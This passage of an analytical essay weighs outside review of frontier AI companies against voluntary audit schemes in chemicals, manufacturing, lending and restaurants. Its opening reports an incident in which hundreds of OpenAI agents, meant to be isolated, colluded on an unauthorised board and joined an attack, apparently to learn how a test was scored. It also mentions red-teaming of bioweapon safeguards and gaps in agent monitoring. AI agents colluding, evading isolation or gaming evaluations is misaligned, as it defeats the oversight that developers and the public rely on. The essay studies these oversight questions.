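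METR and Redwood Research clearly added to public knowledge of the Hugging Face attack by investigating it. On 28 July 2026, soon after the attack, METR set out the questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might need. In August it reported, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to learn how the test they were taking would be scored, and less to steal the answers.

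Those details matter for prevention because a company that thinks it faces one misbehaving agent will watch agents individually, but stopping 700 cooperating agents requires controls on how they communicate. METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident in September, so the investigation informed lawmakers as well as the public.

The investigation's effect on OpenAI is harder to determine. The company had strong reasons to repair its systems even without an outside report, and it was conducting its own inquiry. The investigators got OpenAI to hand over more complete transcripts, which improved the investigation but not necessarily OpenAI's safeguards.

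In separate exercises, outside testers found previously unknown weaknesses in how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

The UK AI Security Institute's work on ChatGPT agent is a better example of a review that led to fixes before a launch. In May 2025, the institute began trying to defeat the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's systems from helping with biological weapons, first in ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released that July, and later in GPT-5. OpenAI reported in September, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by training its filters to recognise the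 attacks.

The institute could find these flaws because OpenAI gave it unusual access, including to prototypes of safeguards and versions of the models that did not refuse harmful requests. The account of the fixes comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that the collaboration worked. Still, engineers can act on a list of specific attacks straight away, and the launch gave them a deadline. A company can much more easily acknowledge an objection to the reasoning in a risk report and leave it for the next edition.

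### An uninvited audit of face analysis

Companies have also fixed faults found by outside reviews they did not request. *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The test used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. All three products made few mistakes on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women. The researchers gave the companies the results before publication.

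In August 2018 Buolamwini, now working with Deborah Raji, retested the three companies and added Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Overall error rate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
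| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Of these cases, this one comes closest to having a comparison group. The three companies named in the first audit all improved sharply, and a year later all three did better than Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named. But the researchers had no 2017 results for those two, so readers can't tell whether they had also improved. They may have started from a worse position. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, so some of the improvement could have come from companies preparing for that test.

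The audit had several advantages over a review of a frontier developer. Anyone could buy access to the software, and the researchers needed no internal documents. They could express the fault as a percentage that journalists would understand, and they named three competitors at once. The companies could largely fix the fault by improving their data and retraining the software. Outsiders can test a released chatbot in much the same way, but they cannot test how a company supervises its internal agents that way.

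The audits are harder to connect to decisions about what to sell. In June 2020, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Both decisions came during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, two years after the first audit. The audits had helped critics make their case, but the protests probably explain the timing.

### Reviews that left no trace

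The companies agreed to every review described here except the face-analysis audits, and they usually chose the reviewer. A company that invites METR may be more willing than most to act on criticism, so these cases can't show what a review would achieve at a company forced to accept one. Even at Anthropic, the initiative came mainly from the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

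The cases also can't show what the companies would have done without outside reviewers. Anthropic's own staff had criticised its first risk report, and they might have caught some of the faults that METR found. It is also unclear whether DeepMind Health would have done the same work with patients without its panel. Anthropic and METR could make their case easier to judge by recording which objections only METR raised and what Anthropic did about each. METR's count of OpenAI's responses on gpt-oss comes close to such a record.

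Reviewers have seldom had both the timing and the assignment they would need to change a release decision, so the lack of a blocked release does not mean that they could never block one. METR reviewed the reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 after Anthropic had released the models. It saw gpt-oss before the launch, but its assignment did not include whether to launch at all. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered agents already in use inside four companies.

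Some reviews may have had effects that the reviewers are not free to report. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 make everything a tester learns from using an unreleased model confidential. A tester who persuaded OpenAI to cancel a model would need the company's written permission to tell anyone why, because the model would remain unreleased. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it still needed OpenAI to approve its summary.

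## What voluntary review achieved in other industries

Too few AI companies have allowed external review to compare them properly with companies that haven't. Researchers have made such comparisons in older industries, some covering thousands of factories, with mixed results. Chemical companies that promised to improve without outside checks cut their pollution no faster than other companies, and auditors hired by the factories they inspected often reported false measurements. Auditors were much more honest when someone other than the factory chose them, paid them and re-checked their work.

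The cases differ in ways that affect how much they can teach AI companies.

| Case | Could outsiders measure the harm? | Did outsiders inspect repeatedly? | Was there an agreed standard? | Who rewarded a good result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Yes, from pollution records | No | Only for management practices | Hardly anyone |
| ISO 14001 | Yes, from pollution records | Yes | Only for management systems | Some large customers |
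| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Yes | Yes, three times a year | Yes, legal limits | A regulator, which punished bad results |
| Audits of private companies' accounts | Yes, from unpaid loans | Yes, usually every year | Yes, accounting rules | Lenders |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Partly | Yes | Yes, a scoring system | Diners |
| Reports on government data requests | Partly, by counting requests | No | No | Users worried about privacy |
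| Frontier AI in late 2026 | Rarely, for the worst risks | At a few companies | No | Few customers |

### Responsible Care without outside checks

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's accident hurt them all. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

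The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. One code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases without specifying how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

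King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, taken from a federal register in which factories must report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

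Companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the decade, so a typical member could truthfully have reported great progress under the programme. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme probably hadn't caused that progress.

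The evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they improved no faster. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, although that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

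King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care worked as a "smoke screen". Membership made good and bad companies look alike, which helped the bad ones most. After an accident, a member could also point to the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. AI companies could use safety frameworks in the same way, since each company writes its own.

The results for non-members are more encouraging for those who hope that a good example will spread. These companies began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox think the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, it put pressure on those companies even though it did little to change its members.

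Responsible Care may also have worked better for accidents than for pollution. Later estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants but had 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. By the same logic, an AI company needs less outside pressure to stop its agents from deleting its own files than to stop them from attacking someone else.

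The programme spread widely regardless of its results. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, and other industries, including electricity, had based programmes on it. Wide adoption is therefore poor evidence that a programme works, and the same applies to the number of AI companies with a safety framework.

King and Lenox's study would be hard to repeat for AI. They could test the companies' claims because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions in the same units. No comparable public register records how often each developer's models attack other systems or evade monitoring.

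### What outside certification added

The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, overhauled the programme in 2002. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on the research, Terry Yosie of the council replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. He also pointed out that the Johannesburg summit on sustainable development had recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives. That recognition came two years after King and Lenox published their results, so a programme can evidently keep a good reputation despite evidence that it isn't working.

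From 2005, members had to hire accredited outside auditors, who visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants. Companies had to renew their certificates every three years. The audit requirement is a useful test because the association imposed it on all members at about the same time.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

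Neither study proves that certification achieved nothing. Serious accidents are rare, so even a large sample could miss a modest improvement. Companies also chose whether to join the association, although both teams tried to correct for this statistically. By 2005 the law already required much of what Responsible Care asked for, so the auditors had less to add.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals but didn't require any particular level of emissions. A company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass. The audits in the White House accord could have the same weakness.

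### ISO 14001

Responsible Care's certification was modelled on ISO 14001, a 1996 international standard for environmental management. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that a company meets the standard by doing what it says it will do and monitoring its progress regularly. The company may choose to have accredited outside auditors verify this. It doesn't have to achieve excellent results, or even comply fully with the law.

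Early studies of ISO 14001 found good results. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that those joining the standard complied better with government regulations. Their *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) covered more than 3,000 facilities that the government regulates as major sources of air pollution. It found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the standard has only weak monitoring and penalties.

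Other studies have been less favourable. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) examined American makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging certification might be worthwhile for large firms. An earlier version reported that certification reduced on-site toxic releases only among the top 10% of emitters and didn't reduce the amount that facilities sent elsewhere.

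ISO 14001 audits seemed to reduce pollution, but very similar audits made no visible difference in Responsible Care. This may be because the programmes covered different plants in different years. But facilities also chose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, while Responsible Care imposed certification on every member. A well-run factory that is already cutting its emissions has more reason to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this, but statistical corrections can miss things that managers know and researchers don't. So some of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 probably arose because better-run factories were more likely to sign up.

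Comparisons of AI companies will have the same difficulty. If companies with embedded evaluators have fewer incidents, this could be because careful companies are more willing to host evaluators. The bias could also make evaluators look less effective than they are, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both acknowledged incidents before they let evaluators in.

Some customers did care about ISO 14001 certification. Potoski and Prakash compare the standard to a club whose members share a good reputation, which makes joining more valuable than doing the same work alone. In 1999, Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get certified. A supplier that refused could lose a large contract, regardless of its public reputation. No customer is known to have demanded that an AI company accept embedded evaluators.

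### Nuclear plants and steam boilers

Some industries have inspected themselves more successfully. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

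The nuclear industry, like frontier AI, had few companies. But regulation limited competition between them, so a plant that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to a cheaper rival. The companies also had a regulator that could close them down. Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes depend on both impartial evaluation and pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. AI companies face some of that pressure, but no American regulator has comparable power over frontier models.

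Koivula and Tlaie give an older example from Germany, where a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association was the first of the organisations now known as TÜV, which inspect cars, medical devices and other products.

The entrepreneurs had a big advantage over AI companies, because a qualified technician could have spotted the fault in the boiler. Evaluators can't yet judge with similar confidence whether a frontier model is safe. Koivula and Tlaie accept that a lasting system would need a formal process for accrediting assessors and standards for what counts as sufficient evidence.

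### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year to measure air and water pollution, then send a report to the state regulator. The factory normally chose and paid the auditor.

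Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran the two-year trial with the regulator. They took 473 factories around two cities and randomly assigned about half to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
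3. Independent engineers re-checked a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
4. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The old system was as bad as everyone involved had told the researchers. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the trial, cost about 40,000, and some auditors evidently skipped some measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in the air, while re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory complying.

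Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one. The improvement therefore came mainly from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories. Better audits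 therefore gave factories little reason to cut pollution unless their violations were extreme.

The size of the effect on pollution is somewhat uncertain because a few factories in the old system had extremely high readings. Capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had good reason to think the readings were genuine, though, because the same factories had long records of violations.

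The trial can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Paying auditors from a central fund would do little if factories could still choose a lenient one.

METR already refuses payment for its evaluations, so it meets part of the second condition. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their reviewers, and nobody routinely re-checks the reviewers' work. Re-checking would be fairly easy for some tests. A second team could give the same model the same biology questions and compare the scores, just as two engineers in Gujarat could compare their measurements of the same chimney. Re-checking a judgement about whether a company's monitoring is adequate would be harder, because two competent teams could honestly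 disagree.

The largest difference is that the audits in Gujarat were compulsory, so a factory couldn't legally refuse an honest auditor. Even so, about 30% of the factories in the trial submitted no audit in a given year, some because they claimed to be exempt. An AI company under no legal requirement can decline an assigned reviewer. The trial therefore shows how to make compulsory reviews more honest, but provides little evidence about whether companies would volunteer for review.

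### Borrowers who pay for an audit

Many private companies volunteer to have their accounts audited because lenders reward them for it. American law generally doesn't require unlisted companies to have an audit. In *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (2011), the accounting researcher Michael Minnis used a large database of these companies to compare those that had audits with those that didn't. Audited companies paid significantly lower interest rates. Lenders also relied more on audited figures when setting rates, which made sense because those figures better predicted a company's future cash flows.

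An audit that lowers the interest rate on a $5 million loan by half a percentage point saves the borrower $25,000 a year, which can be enough to cover the cost of the audit. The study's main weakness is that companies chose whether to have an audit. Healthier companies may have been more likely to choose one, and they might have paid less interest anyway.

In 2004 Britain raised the turnover below which a private company could go without an audit from £1 million to £5.6 million, which made audits voluntary for thousands of companies that had been required to have them. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman studied these companies in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits* (2011). They found that companies that kept their audits received better credit ratings, although they were doing nothing new, and that companies that dropped them received worse ratings.

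The companies that kept their audits benefited because they now had a choice. When the law required every company to have an audit, no one could tell from an audit how confident a company was in its accounts, which is a disadvantage of compulsory review. But the study measured credit ratings, not the interest companies paid, and firms that dropped their audits may have been in trouble for other reasons.

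Lenders are close to ideal customers for an audit. They lose their own money if the accounts are wrong, and they soon find out, because some borrowers stop paying. A bank with thousands of loans can learn whether audited companies default less often. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier AI. An evaluator can say that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but there have been no catastrophes to check such predictions against. Lenders can also reward an audited company with a lower interest rate, while the people who would suffer most from an AI catastrophe don't set the price of anything the company buys.

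### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with a letter grade for hygiene. Inspectors had long scored restaurants out of 100, but few diners saw the results. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, while display was voluntary in others.

Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the change in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). After the cards appeared, hygiene scores rose by similar amounts whether display was compulsory or voluntary, and restaurants' revenue began to depend more on their hygiene. Jin and Leslie also estimated, by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, that the cards had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

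The theory of unravelling predicts the similar results for voluntary display. Every restaurant had been inspected and given a card, and diners could learn this from the cards in neighbouring windows, so a restaurant that didn't display its card was probably hiding a bad grade. Restaurants could have posted good inspection reports before 1998, but diners wouldn't have known what to make of restaurants that didn't.

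More complete data did not support the health benefit. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began. Illness then fell as the outbreak ended, including in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

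The higher scores are also open to question. After the cards appeared, a suspicious number of restaurants scored just above 90. Some had probably made the last few improvements needed for an A, but inspectors may also have been reluctant to deny an A over one or two points. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that a New York restaurant's grade poorly predicted its results at the next inspection.

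AI companies could respond to a public grade in the same way, by improving whatever it measures. A grade based on test results would be especially vulnerable to this, since developers can train models on similar tests. Judging a grading scheme by whether harmful incidents become rarer would be safer, but that requires reliable records of incidents.

The voluntary part of the Los Angeles scheme is easier to imitate. The review itself would have to be compulsory, but if a public body reviewed every frontier developer and let each choose whether to publish its result, outsiders could infer much more from a developer's silence than they can today.

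### Reports on government requests for user data

Technology companies have copied each other's transparency practices before. In April 2010 Google published figures on how often governments asked it for user information or told it to remove material. Few large companies followed at first. In 2011 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, began rating companies on how well they protected users from government demands, including whether they published such figures. Twitter issued its first such report in July 2012 and Microsoft in March 2013.

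In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. Some suggested that the agency was collecting data directly from large internet companies, which the companies denied. Facebook published its first report that August, Yahoo in September and Apple in November. Verizon and AT&T followed in early 2014, and Amazon in 2015.

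More large companies began reporting in the eight months after the leak than in the three years before it. Without a comparison group, we can't prove from the dates what caused this, but Google's example alone had clearly not been enough. Its reports probably made the later ones easier to produce, because companies under sudden pressure could copy the format. Embedded evaluators may be spreading in a similar way, with Anthropic providing an example to follow and the Hugging Face attack creating much of the pressure.

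The companies also had a common opponent in the government, which restricted what they could reveal about national security orders. Several of them, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, went to court for permission to publish more. In January 2014 the Justice Department agreed to let them publish the number of orders they received in broad ranges. Congress wrote similar rules into law the following year.

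These reports were much easier to copy than an outside review of AI safety would be. A company's legal department already had to track the government's requests, so counting them took little extra work. A high number reflected badly on the government more than on the company. By contrast, if an AI developer reports that its agents escaped control 80 times, people will blame the developer.

The practice of publishing figures spread, but no outsider routinely verified them. Companies also counted requests in different ways, which made the figures hard to compare. The public learned a good deal about the scale of the requests, but the reports did not stop governments from making them. Google receives many times more requests than it did in 2010, partly because it has more users.
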